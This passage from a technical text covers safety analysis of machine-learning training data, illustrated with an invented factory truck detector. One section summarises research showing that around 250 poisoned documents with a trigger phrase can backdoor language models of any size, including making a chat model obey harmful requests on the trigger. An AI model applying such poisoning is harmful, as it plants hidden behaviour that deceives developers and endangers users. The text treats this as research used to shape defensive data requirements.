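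The checklist has grown since then. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, puts it at 1,470 entries, and Carter and colleagues put it at 1,469. The numbering starts at zero, which may explain the difference.

No single application needs all of these entries. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (*Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, 2017) adapted the checklist to stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. They started with about 750 entries, discarded irrelevant ones, merged duplicates and specified exactly what an image must show to satisfy each of the rest. This left 117. They then searched five groups of public test datasets for at least one example of each entry. They found examples of 48, but 50 appeared in none of the datasets. The missing cases included dried mud on one lens and a large concave mirror that shows an upside-down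 copy of the scene. Many factories hang mirrors at blind corners, so the truck's team would probably want images of those.

CV-HAZOP covers only part of a data impact analysis. Zendel explains that a "hazard" in the checklist is mostly a loss of image quality, whereas a safety engineer means something that could injure people. The team still has to work out whether glare on a wet floor could keep the truck from braking. Because the underlying model follows light from its source to the algorithm, it leaves out annotators, so the team would need other prompts to find wrong labels.

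### The data FMEA

In an FMEA, analysts list how each part of a system could fail and trace each failure to its effect on the next level up. Carter and colleagues propose a data FMEA, in which the parts are the features that the data should contain, such as postures or lighting conditions, along with the sources, samples and signals that supply them.

Their data FMEA has three main inputs: the hazard assessment of the whole system, which shows how dangerous it would be for each function to fail; the draft data requirements; and the plan for obtaining data, which may explain what data the developers need and why. The developers keep links in both directions between the data FMEA and the hazard assessment. If the truck's safety engineers later decide that a collision would be more serious than they thought, because the truck will tow heavier loads, they can follow the links to find every data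 defect that might contribute to a collision.

Tracing data defects to hazards before collecting data lets developers set priorities. Carter and colleagues point out that common dataset checks instead compare the number of examples of each feature with an expected number, regardless of the feature's importance. In these checks, a shortage of 500 images of people carrying boxes looks as bad as the same shortage of images of people crouching.

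After collection, the developers use the data FMEA as a checklist for the dataset. They look for every feature whose absence would have serious consequences. If one is missing, they can create synthetic data or write a requirement for another part of the system. The truck's team might generate images of crouching workers with a simulator, or require a scanner that can detect objects at ankle height. The developers add any remaining gaps to the list for the certification authority.

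Carter and colleagues illustrate the data FMEA with an extract from CV-HAZOP that gives each entry's location, guide word, consequence and risk. They say that further steps would add the expected effect on the machine-learning model and, if figures become available, a probability. Their example therefore omits the hardest part of the analysis, predicting what a model will learn from defective data.

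### Dataset safety analysis for road vehicles

Abbaspour and colleagues explain that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends a safety analysis of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. Different defects arise at each stage. The requirements for the truck's dataset might not mention the night shift. If they do, the design might specify night images from only one camera in one aisle. Even if the design is sound, annotators might overlook people in dark clothing.

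Engineers first map each of the AI system's safety requirements, and each aspect of the ODD, to requirements for the dataset. They then apply ISO's data properties to derive more. For example, engineers whose system must detect pedestrians in rain would request rainy images, but they would have no reason to request test images from different streets until they considered independence. Abbaspour and colleagues list taking all the data from the same streets, weather and traffic as a common violation of independence. Engineers repeat the analysis throughout the dataset's life, and each round may add requirements.

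They compare four techniques for this work. They assign HAZOP and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and decisions, to the requirements and design stages, when the aim is to discover as many kinds of problem as possible. They assign fault trees and FMEA to design and implementation, when there is something more definite to examine. Each technique has a weakness:

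- HAZOP takes a lot of labour and depends on the judgement of experts.
- A fault tree can be built only for a hazard that somebody has already named.
- FMEA can miss defects that are dangerous only in combination.
- STPA produces many scenarios, which are hard to put in order of priority.

Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four techniques. Their comparison is qualitative and gives no count of the defects each technique finds, so a team with time for only one or two has little evidence to guide its choice.

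### Analysing the process that makes the data

A team that inspects a dataset may discover that it has no images from winter. To find out why and prevent the same gap in future datasets, the team has to examine how people requested, collected and processed the images.

In *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, adapt a technique that manufacturers use to find weaknesses in production lines. They divide machine learning into eleven steps. Five come before training: collecting data requests, collecting data, ingesting the data (importing them into storage), validating them and preprocessing them. The other six are training the model, tuning it, analysing it, deploying it, validating it, and analysing feedback from its use. For each step they list possible failures and good practices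 that could prevent them.

Many of the failures are ordinary. If a request for data takes too long to fulfil, the images may show the wrong season, so the request should state the season, place and time of day. During ingestion, two sensors' clocks may be out of sync, or a software update may change the format of the data. Engineers can detect dirt on a sensor by comparing its readings with earlier ones. Schmitt and colleagues advise against letting a deployed model continue to learn, because it could acquire behaviour that nobody has tested.

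Their template comes with failures, causes and good practices already filled in, which saves time, but teams should examine the suggestions critically. In the preprocessing step, for example, the template's advice for inadequate feature engineering (the conversion of raw data into useful inputs) is to document the transformations. Good records would help engineers find the fault but would not correct it.

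Analysing the process and analysing the content reveal different problems. Suppose the truck's labelling software saves only the first 20 boxes in each image. People inspecting the content might notice unlabelled workers in crowded scenes, but a process analysis could find the limit before anybody labels an image. But every step of the process can also run as planned and still produce a dataset without crouching workers, if nobody thought to request them. Schmitt and colleagues list an incomplete request as a possible failure and advise teams to define the problem clearly and consult experts in the field, though this prevents the omission only if those experts think of crouching workers.

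Schmitt and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet demonstrated the method's benefits with a proof of concept. For now, the case for it rests mainly on the manufacturing technique's long record.

### Five defects in the truck's data

The table below applies the procedure to five invented defects. Severity rates the worst plausible outcome as 3 for death or permanent injury, 2 for an injury that heals, and 1 for damage or delay.

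| Defect | Cause | Effect on the model | Effect on the truck | Severity | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crouching workers | The crew filmed in the aisles, not at the machines | Misses more people who crouch | Does not brake for them | 3 | At least 300 crouching people in the test data, filmed independently, and others in the training data | Count them by person and recording day, then measure the miss rate |
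| Boxes begin too late | Annotators waited until the whole worker was visible | Ignores people who are partly hidden | Brakes late | 3 | A box within one frame of a head or limb appearing | A second annotator relabels 200 sequences |
| Too much reflective clothing | The crew asked everybody to wear a vest | May look for vests instead of people | May not brake for a visitor | 3 | At least a quarter of people without reflective clothing, by day and by night | Compare miss rates with and without vests |
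| Camera calibration out of date | A technician fitted a new bracket but kept the old settings | None | Overestimates distances and brakes late | 3 | New calibration after any work on the camera | Measure the distance to a floor marker before each shift |
| No coats or sacks on the floor | Staff tidied the hall before filming | Mistakes them for people | Stops suddenly, and the load may fall | 2 | Images of ordinary clutter from every work area | Count false stops during hour-long test runs |

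Some of the numbers have a clear justification. The 300 crouching people match the earlier calculation for a miss rate below 1%. The limit on late boxes comes from the truck's speed. At 8 km/h it covers 2.2 metres a second, or 22 centimetres between frames at ten frames a second. If the annotators drew boxes five frames late and the detector learned to do the same, the truck would travel an extra 1.1 metres before it began to brake. The figure of a quarter for people without vests is only a judgement, and the team would have to test whether it is enough.

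The calibration defect does not affect the model at all. The detector draws a correct box, and the error arises in the conventional routine that turns the box into a distance. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the floor. It sees the feet of a worker 6 metres away at about 14° below the horizontal, because

distance = camera height ÷ tan(angle) = 1.5 ÷ tan(14°) ≈ 6 metres

If the new bracket tilts the camera down one degree more than the settings specify, the feet appear higher in the image. The routine then calculates an angle of 13° and a distance of 6.5 metres, which overstates the truck's available stopping distance by half a metre. An analysis limited to the training and test sets would not find this defect.

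The table also shows how an FMEA can miss combinations of defects, since each row describes only one. A visitor without a vest who crouches to tie a shoelace is affected by two of them. If 5% of people crouch, 5% wear no vest, and the two are unrelated, only 1 person in 400 does both. A test set of 1,000 people would then contain about 50 examples of each feature but only two or three of the combination.

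### Rating the risk

Four of the five defects have the same severity, so the team needs another way to put them in order. Many FMEA teams calculate a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each rating usually runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means the problem is hard to detect. Schmitt and colleagues use this number in their template.

Chambers (2025) gives an example much like the truck in slides for the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The slides present it as a concept rather than official policy. The vision system of an automated guided vehicle misreads its surroundings because of new lighting or unusual poses, and fails to detect a person in its path. The ratings are 9 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 7 for detection, so the risk priority number is 9 × 5 × 7 = 315.

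This number is less precise than it looks. If each of those ratings could reasonably be one point higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from 192 to 480. Multiplying the ratings can also rank risks in a questionable order. A possibly fatal defect with ratings of 10, 3 and 3 scores 90, while a nuisance with ratings of 4, 6 and 5 scores 120. A team can avoid this by dealing with the most severe defects first and using the other ratings only to rank defects of equal severity.

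Occurrence is particularly hard to define for data. It could mean the chance that the dataset lacks crouching workers, how often the truck meets a crouching person, or how often the detector misses one. Once the data exist, a team can settle the first by inspecting them, but the other two remain uncertain. Detection is ambiguous too. In Chambers's example, the existing controls are human monitoring and visual alarms, which work while the vehicle is in use. A data team might instead rate the chance of finding the defect before release. Two teams could therefore give the same defect very different numbers and both be right by their own definitions.

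Ratings can also determine how much evidence a team must produce, as with the data safety assurance levels in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance.

### Cases that nobody thinks of

The club's guidance describes a 2020 HAZOP in which the team used the club's own guide words and still missed several failures. The facilitator realised that the team had not considered an overload of data, or what would happen if a system kept rejecting bad data for a long time. The truck could easily have the second problem. If its software discards blurred frames, losing one is harmless, but steam from a washing bay could make it discard every frame for ten seconds while the truck keeps moving.

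Several practices can make such omissions less likely. The club recommends reviewing past accidents that involved data, and requires teams to consider missing and hidden data explicitly. Abbaspour and colleagues describe "error guessing", in which engineers use their experience of similar systems to add test cases that the written requirements would not suggest. In their example, a vision system mistakes shadows for obstacles, so the engineers look for real images that contain the problem and create synthetic ones.

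Analysts can also examine the system at several levels. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, adapts HAZOP in this way to systems that contain learned components. For the truck, the guide word "late" could mean late braking at the vehicle level, late detection at the ML component level, and late boxes at the dataset level. An analyst who thinks of late braking first can then search the lower levels for causes.

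STPA is useful for hazards that arise without any faulty item of data. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, human or machine, that give commands and receive feedback, and ask when a command, or the lack of one, would be unsafe. For example, a building manager might replace the factory's yellowish lamps with white ones without telling the data team. The training images were correct when the crew took them, the labels are right and the new lamps work well, but the detector now receives images unlike those it learned from. STPA would direct attention to the missing message between the building manager and the data team. Abbaspour and colleagues likewise give distribution shift as an example of a hazard STPA can capture.

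These techniques add to the list of known defects but cannot show that it is complete. The truck therefore still needs protection that does not depend on the list, such as a low speed limit where people work.

### Predicting what a model will learn

In an ordinary FMEA, an engineer can usually predict what a failed part will do. If a valve sticks shut, fluid stops flowing. The effect of a data defect on a learned model is much harder to predict. A detector pretrained on millions of other images might recognise crouching workers without any examples from the factory. It might also fail for a reason nobody on the team considered.

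The evidence for CV-HAZOP only partly answers this objection. Zendel found that stereo-vision algorithms made significantly more errors in the parts of images that the checklist identified as difficult. But most of those algorithms followed rules written by programmers, so their weaknesses were easier to reason about than those of a trained detector.

The team should therefore treat each predicted effect on a model as a hypothesis. For serious hazards, it can assume that the effect is real until a test shows otherwise. This is cautious but can create unnecessary work, as developers may spend a week filming people whom the detector would have found anyway. They can reduce this work by testing the most severe predictions first.

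A data requirement can also introduce a new defect. If the crew films all the crouching workers in one afternoon beside a green machine, the model may learn to associate crouching people with green machines. The team should therefore analyse its requirements in the same way as the original data. Here, it could also require the crouching workers to appear in several areas and on several days.

### Comparing analysts and methods

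Zendel and colleagues found that analysts could interpret the same general CV-HAZOP entry in considerably different ways when applying it to a specific task, so two competent analysts can reach different conclusions from the same checklist. In an earlier trial on stereo vision, six experts judged 289 of 947 entries relevant, rejected 552 and left 106 undecided. The later adaptation for stereo vision produced only 117 entries. This reduction shows how strongly the results depend on the rules that analysts adopt, but it does not directly measure disagreement, because much of it came from merging duplicates and setting stricter definitions.

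Zendel and colleagues responded by agreeing on a single description for each entry and revising the list after its first use. At least two people analysed each dataset, and the researchers removed disputed entries from the evaluation. Removing them was reasonable for a comparison of algorithms, but in a safety analysis a disputed entry is worth keeping because one analyst may have noticed something that the other missed.

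No published study appears to have had several independent teams analyse the same machine-learning dataset, or one team analyse it using HAZOP, FMEA and STPA, and then compared the findings with faults that emerged in use. It is therefore unclear how many dangerous defects a typical analysis misses, or which technique misses the fewest.

A developer can roughly estimate how many defects have been missed by asking two groups to analyse the same collection plan separately. Suppose one group finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are common to both. The second group has found half of the first group's defects. If it has also found half of all defects, the total is about 30. Together the groups have found 25, so about five remain. The calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. Experts with similar training tend to overlook the same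 things, so the true number of missed defects is probably higher.

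## Controlled experiments: changing the data and measuring the effect

Expert analysts may predict that a detector trained without images of crouching workers will miss people who crouch. Developers can test that prediction by training such a detector. In a controlled experiment, they change the data by a known amount, keep everything else the same, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Koh and Liang ran a small experiment of this kind when they deleted 20 children from a hospital dataset.

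### The basic design

Suppose the truck's developers have 10,000 training images, 400 of which show crouching workers, and want to know how much those 400 matter. They prepare three versions of the training data: the full set, the set without the 400 crouching images, and the set without 400 other images picked at random. They train the same type of network on each version, with the same settings, and test all three networks on the same data. The third network shows how much performance drops simply because there are fewer images.

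Two detectors trained on identical data can behave differently, so the developers train each version several times with different random seeds. The results below are invented.

| Training data | Miss rate for crouching people in five runs | Average | Average for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 images | 5%, 7%, 6%, 9%, 8% | 7% | 1.0% |
| Without 400 random images | 6%, 8%, 7%, 9%, 5% | 7% | 1.0% |
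| Without the 400 crouching images | 19%, 31%, 24%, 35%, 26% | 27% | 1.0% |

Removing random images left the average unchanged, so the missing postures caused the increase to 27%, not the smaller dataset. The runs in the last row differ by up to 16 percentage points, so a team that trained only once might have reported 19% or 35%. The problem would again be hard to see in the overall miss rate, which would rise only from about 1.1% to 1.3% if 1% of the people in the test data crouch.

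Developers can also vary the amount of data. If they train detectors with 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 night images, they can see where the miss rate at night stops falling. These measurements would be a much better basis for requiring 2,000 night images than a guess. If the miss rate is still falling steeply at 2,000, the requirement is too low.

The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The crouching experiment takes 15 training runs to answer one question, which is reasonable for a small detector but not for a very large model. Influence functions avoid the retraining, but they are least reliable for large deletions such as a whole subgroup. The result also depends on which pretrained network is used, because removing the 400 crouching images may have little effect with one and a large effect with another.

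### Training, test and operational data

The effect of a data defect depends on which dataset contains it. Wrong labels in the training data change the model, while wrong labels in the test data change only its score. Operational data usually have no labels, but their inputs can be faulty, for example when dust on a camera lens blurs the image. Such faults don't change the model, but they give it worse information than it had during testing.

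*The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) compared the effects of defects in the training data only, in the test data only, and in both. Corrupting the test inputs in effect simulated poor operational data, while corrupting the test labels simulated a faulty measurement.

In the comparison, classifiers trained on complete data did badly when the test data had missing values, and with enough gaps they did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Classifiers whose training data also had gaps did better. The experiments used tables of records, not images, but they suggest a risk for the truck. If a quality check deletes every blurred frame from the training data, the detector may do worse when steam from the washing bay fogs the lens.

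### Six measures of data quality

Budach and colleagues defined six measures of a dataset, each with a best score of 1, and wrote programs that lowered the score on one measure at a time. In the table below, a feature is an input column, such as a customer's age, and a target is the answer the model should give.

| Measure | Definition | How the researchers degraded it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation | 1 minus the average share of entries that someone would have to replace so that each value has only one name | Gave some entries new names, as if "New York" also appeared as "NYC" |
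| Completeness | Share of feature values that are present | Replaced values at random with a placeholder |
| Feature accuracy | For categories, the share of correct entries; for numbers, 1 minus (average error ÷ average true value) | Swapped categories at random and added noise to numbers |
| Target accuracy | The same calculation for the targets | Swapped labels at random and added noise to numbers |
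| Uniqueness | (distinct rows − 1) ÷ (all rows − 1) | Added exact copies of rows |
| Target class balance | 1 minus (sum of the size differences between pairs of classes ÷ the worst-case sum) | Made some classes larger and others smaller |

For example, a dataset with 1,000 images that contain a person and 250 that do not has a size difference of 750 between its classes. In the worst case, with no images in the smaller class, the difference would be 1,000. The dataset's class balance is therefore 1 − 750/1,000 = 0.25.

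The researchers tested 15 algorithms, five for each of three tasks: classification (choosing a category), regression (predicting a number) and clustering (grouping similar cases). Each task had three datasets. The classification datasets covered 1,000 German loans, 1,473 responses to an Indonesian survey on contraception, and 7,032 customers of a fictional telephone company. For most measures, the researchers increased the share of corrupted data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, repeated each step with five random seeds and averaged the results.

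They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The main results for classification were:

- With up to 20% of the training labels wrong, most algorithms lost no more than 10% of F1.
- With less than 40% of the training values missing, performance did not fall significantly.
- With half the feature accuracy gone from the test data, the linear models lost about 10%.
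- With 20% of the test labels wrong, the models looked up to about 10% worse than they were. At 40%, the telephone company's classifiers appeared to be worse than a trivial rule.
- Duplicates and inconsistent names mattered little, although a small neural network trained on the 1,000 loans suffered from even a few duplicates.
- Imbalance between classes mattered little until it became extreme.

Regression was more sensitive to poor data. Its performance fell proportionally more than data quality when values were missing or when features or targets were inaccurate. Clustering was affected mostly by missing values and inaccurate features.

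A journal version by Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025), *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*, extends the comparison to 19 algorithms. In *Cleaning the Mirror*, a magazine article about the study, Meneses writes that it covered ten datasets and nearly 5,000 experiments, and that even small amounts of label noise made many algorithms falter. This is a more pessimistic result than the 2022 version reported.

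The errors in these experiments were scattered at random, and consistent errors do more harm, so the results don't show that the truck's developers can tolerate 20% wrong labels. If 1% of the people in the factory images are crouching and the annotators miss every crouching person, target accuracy for people is still 0.99.

The measures also cannot detect that a kind of case is missing. Completeness measures only whether the cells in the table are filled in, so a dataset with no night images could score a perfect 1. Class balance compares examples with people to examples without, so it would not show that all the people are standing. Uniqueness counts only exact copies, so thousands of nearly identical video frames could also score 1. The six measures are therefore data-quality checks and cannot replace an impact analysis.

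### Label errors in images of streets

Annotators can fail to label an object in an image. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four widely used image collections to study how often this happens. Two of the collections, KITTI and Cityscapes, show streets. Over three rounds, annotators marked every object they could find. Others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people chose a class for each box. Experts then searched a sample of images for objects that were still missing.

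The original KITTI labels left out 41.5% of the visible objects, and the new ones left out 11.6%. The first figure is a little unfair to KITTI because it includes objects in areas that the dataset's makers had marked as "don't care". On a stricter count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the annotators largely agreed on, the missing boxes amounted to 2.4% of the original total for KITTI and 3.6% for Cityscapes.

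Which count matters depends on the hazard. In images from a typical camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall at about 30 metres (1.7 × 700 ÷ 40). The factory truck takes more than 13 seconds to travel that far, so missing labels for people who appear smaller are a minor defect. At 100 km/h, the trip takes just over a second, so the same missing labels are more serious for a car.

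Penquitt and colleagues scored the same detectors against the old and new labels. The scores changed, but the ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same. Developers can therefore use imperfect test labels to pick the best of several versions, but not to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, because the labels may be wrong more often than that.

Random errors in the test labels made Budach and colleagues' models look worse than they were, but omitting people who are hard to see can make a detector look better at finding people, which matters most. Suppose the truck's test images contain 1,000 people, and annotators drew boxes around 900 of them. The detector finds 891 of the 900, so its measured miss rate is 1%. The other 100 were hard for the annotators to see and are also hard for the detector, which finds only 50 of them. The real miss rate is 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%. The test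 also counts the 50 correct detections of unlabelled people as false alarms.

Software can help to find such errors, but its performance on simulated errors is a poor guide to its performance on real ones. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) inserts artificial errors, trains a model to spot them, and reports better results than existing methods on both simulated and real errors. But when Penquitt and colleagues tested current methods on the real errors from their relabelling, methods that had done well on artificial errors struggled to find most of the real ones without raising many false alarms. The same doubt applies to any experiment with artificial defects, including most of those described here. For example, deleting boxes at random does not reproduce the errors of tired annotators, who do not miss people at random.

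### Poisoning: the share or the number of bad examples

Data requirements often limit the share of data that can be defective, for example by allowing no more than 0.1% of labels to be wrong. Experiments on poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, suggest that a share is the wrong unit for some defects.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, using more text for larger models. To create a backdoor (harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger phrase), they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing the trigger followed by gibberish. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

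The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, but not with 100. It worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard amount of training text for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than twentyfold difference.

The pattern held in other settings. The researchers took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples had been used in training. They found the same when they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly.

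A likely reason why clean data failed to dilute the poison is that it never contained the trigger phrase, so it provided no training signal to change what the model does after that phrase. Randomly wrong labels are different, because correct labels on similar cases contradict them.

The truck's data could contain an accidental version of this. Suppose 250 images show a safety display with mannequins in orange helmets. The annotators correctly draw no boxes around the mannequins, and no person in the training data wears an orange helmet. The detector might learn to ignore anything in an orange helmet, and adding 50,000 images of workers in white helmets might not help. Test data without orange helmets would not expose the fault. Souly and colleagues studied language models and deliberate attacks, so their figure of 250 can't be assumed to apply to image detectors. But their result is a good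 reason to check whether defects share a feature before deciding that there are too few to matter. A requirement could limit the percentage of labels with random errors and separately require counterexamples for any feature that always appears with the same label.

### Degrading data on purpose for the US Army

The US Army has explored controlled degradation as part of its safety process for weapons. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* (2024), describe a project by an Army armaments centre, the company OptTek and the University of Alabama in Huntsville. They adopt the six measures from Budach and colleagues and suggest a minimum value for each, based on how reliable the system's sensors and data links are likely to be. Engineers then degrade a dataset to a chosen value, see how the system performs, and add any failures to the FMEA.

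The paper describes this procedure but reports no results from it, so the case for its benefit still rests on argument. If the truck's developers expect to lose 5% of camera frames in operation, they could apply the procedure by deleting 5% of the frames from recorded journeys and replaying those journeys to the braking software.

The experimenters would have to choose carefully which frames to delete. An hour of film at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so losing 1,800 of them gives a completeness of 0.95, however the losses are distributed. If the lost frames are scattered, the truck usually brakes one frame late and travels an extra 22 centimetres. If they are lost in 18 bursts of ten seconds each, the truck can travel 22 metres without receiving a frame.

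### A safety score that weights errors by cost

Werner and colleagues also propose a way to summarise the results of such tests. Ordinary accuracy, like a standard loss, counts every mistake equally. Salman, Ghubaish and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Score as an Evaluation Metric for Machine Learning Models*, had dealt with a similar problem in software that detects computer intrusions. Their safety score multiplies the number of each outcome by a weight:

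safety score = (w_tp × tp + w_tn × tn) ÷ (w_tp × tp + w_tn × tn + w_fp × fp + w_fn × fn)

For the truck, tp (true positives) is the number of images in which the detector correctly reports a person, and tn (true negatives) is the number in which it correctly reports nobody. False positives (fp) are false alarms, and false negatives (fn) are missed people. An expert estimates the cost of each outcome, and each outcome's weight is its cost divided by the sum of all four. Werner and colleagues recommend basing the costs on the severity categories in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system-safety standard, to make them less subjective.

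Petty (2025), in *Two Quantitative Methods for Measuring and Comparing the Performance of Binary Classifiers*, uses illustrative weights of 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, with the largest for false positives. The paper's running example is recognising military targets, where a false positive could presumably mean firing at the wrong thing. For the truck, missed people should get the largest weight, so the example below uses 0.90 for fn, 0.09 for fp, 0.009 for tp and 0.001 for tn. Two detectors are tested on 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a person.

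| | Missed people | False alarms | Accuracy | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 5 | 10 | 98.5% | 0.24 |
| Detector B | 1 | 14 | 98.5% | 0.45 |

For detector A, the correct outcomes contribute 0.009 × 95 + 0.001 × 890 = 1.745. The errors contribute 0.09 × 10 + 0.90 × 5 = 5.4. The score is 1.745 ÷ 7.145 ≈ 0.24. The two detectors have the same accuracy, but B, which misses fewer people, scores clearly higher.

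Petty points out that the score depends on how common positive cases were in the test, and proposes replacing the test counts with the numbers expected in use. This correction can change the decision. If only 1% of the truck's operational images contain a person, A scores slightly higher than B (0.425 against 0.419) because its fewer false alarms then outweigh its higher miss rate.

Petty also describes cost curves, an older method that plots expected cost against the proportion of positive cases. In this example the curves would cross at about 1.1%. B has the lower expected cost when people appear more often than that, and A does when they appear less often.

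A safety engineer should probably object to that result, because the weights make a missed person only ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio were 1,000 to 1, B would be the better choice unless people appeared in fewer than about 1 image in 9,000. The choice between the detectors depends heavily on this ratio, which is a judgement that can't be seen in the final score.

The formula also needs a cost for correct outcomes, and raising that cost improves the score. If an expert sensibly assigns zero cost to correct detections and correct reports of an empty aisle, the score is zero for any detector that makes a mistake and undefined for one that makes none. Petty notes both problems. The score is also not a probability of safe operation, so it has no natural threshold for when a system is safe enough. It is most useful for comparing versions under the same weights, preferably within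 each subgroup, with the miss rates printed beside it.

### How many test cases a rare subgroup needs

Every experiment of this kind ends with a test, and for a rare subgroup the test is often too small. Suppose the detector's true miss rate for crouching people is p. The chance that it finds all of n independent people is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, developers look for the value at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

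(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It explains the earlier requirement for 300 crouching people and no misses, since 3/300 is 1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 people with no misses. The exact equation is better for small samples. For ten cases with no misses, the rule gives 30% instead of the correct 26%.

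However, a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of finding all 300 people. The developers could plan a larger test that allows some misses. To support the same 1% claim, they need about 475 cases if they allow one miss and about 630 if they allow two. They should fix the size of the test beforehand, because a team that keeps adding cases until the detector passes can eventually accept one that is not good enough. They also need new test cases if they retrain the detector after a failure.

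Random filming is a slow way to find rare cases. If 1 visitor in 400 is crouching without a vest, the developers would need to film about 120,000 visitors to get 300 examples. Staging the situation is better, as long as the staged examples vary as much as the real ones.

The cases must also be independent. Filming 30 workers ten times each gives 300 images, but if the detector finds a worker once it will probably find the same worker again. Survey statisticians have a standard correction:

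effective number = number of images ÷ [1 + (images per person − 1) × correlation]

With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 images are equivalent to 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55 independent ones, and the limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. The developers can't estimate the correlation from a test without any misses, so they must take it from other data or assume a cautious value.

Testing many subgroups also raises the chance that a poor detector passes at least one test. A detector that misses exactly 1% of people in a subgroup has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-case test. If it were that poor in 20 subgroups, it would have a 64% chance of passing in at least one of them. To keep that chance at 5%, the developers would need about 600 cases without a miss in each subgroup. Few teams can collect that many for every entry in a long FMEA, so they need the severity ratings to decide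 where to concentrate their testing.

### Probing the model instead of describing the data

All of these methods start from a human description of the conditions that matter, such as night, rain or crouching. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a SAFECOMP 2024 position paper, Ryan and McDermid argue that engineers rely too much on such descriptions. A model works on arrays of numbers, so the conditions in which it performs poorly need not be the ones that people find difficult. In one of their examples, a detector identified street art on a building as a bus. Few analysts would have listed murals as a hazardous condition. Fog might impair a driver's performance more than the model's.

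Ryan and McDermid fear that adding more detail to the ODD, and more data to match, will fill a few gaps at high cost and create false confidence. They want engineers to examine the trained model instead to find out where it works, then protect the system against the gaps, for example with a monitor that detects when the model is outside its real limits. Engineers would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and nothing else could deal with it more effectively.

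Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, recommends nearly the opposite to the US Navy. Nagy accepts that testing a model's output is always important, but argues that it reveals little about the size and composition of the training data. For example, sensors fail and communication links drop out in service, and a developer can check directly whether the training data contain enough examples of these failures.

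Probing does not remove the need for human descriptions, although the objection to relying on them is a good one. Even at 100 by 100 pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white images, nearly all of which look like noise. Somebody has to decide which images are worth trying and which wrong answers would be dangerous. Ryan and McDermid start from an ODD written by people and use probing to refine it. They say they are unsure how feasible their approach is, in part because engineers would have to translate whatever they find inside the model into real-world conditions.

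Werner and colleagues took a neural network that steers a simulated car behind another car and used an optimisation program to search for failures. In one search, they looked for situations in which the network would turn when it should drive straight on. They found several, but none of them could occur in the simulation, and the researchers could recognise this only because they knew which conditions were possible there.

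Two other searches varied how the leading car drove. One aimed to minimise the gap between the cars, and the other to draw the following car away from the middle of the road. They found manoeuvres that made the network drive into the car in front or off the road. Nobody had to think of those manoeuvres in advance, which is the advantage Ryan and McDermid hope for. But the researchers had chosen what to vary and what counted as unsafe, much as a HAZOP team chooses its guide words.

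Probing also can't guide the first data collection, because it needs a trained model. For the truck, the developers could use the expert analysis to decide what to film, then vary posture, clothing and lighting in a simulator to look for failures that nobody predicted. If the detector missed people carrying ladders, a controlled experiment would show whether adding images of them fixes the fault and whether it makes the detector worse at anything else.

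## Observation: what operational data reveal

Once the factory truck enters service, it will encounter people, lighting and faults that its developers neither filmed nor simulated. The model's weights are usually fixed by then, although the incoming data keep changing. Engineers can record and study those data to check the predictions in their FMEA and find hazards missing from it.

### How new data affect a fixed model

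The simplest problem is an unfamiliar condition, such as the cold store where everyone wears a padded hood. Slower changes can matter too. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from intensive-care records. The researchers trained it on patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to those from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

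Sensors age, and technicians replace them. A scratched lens cover may lower the contrast of the truck's images a little each month, while a new camera can change the colours at once. The people around the truck also change, and temporary staff who don't know its routes may walk where permanent staff never do.

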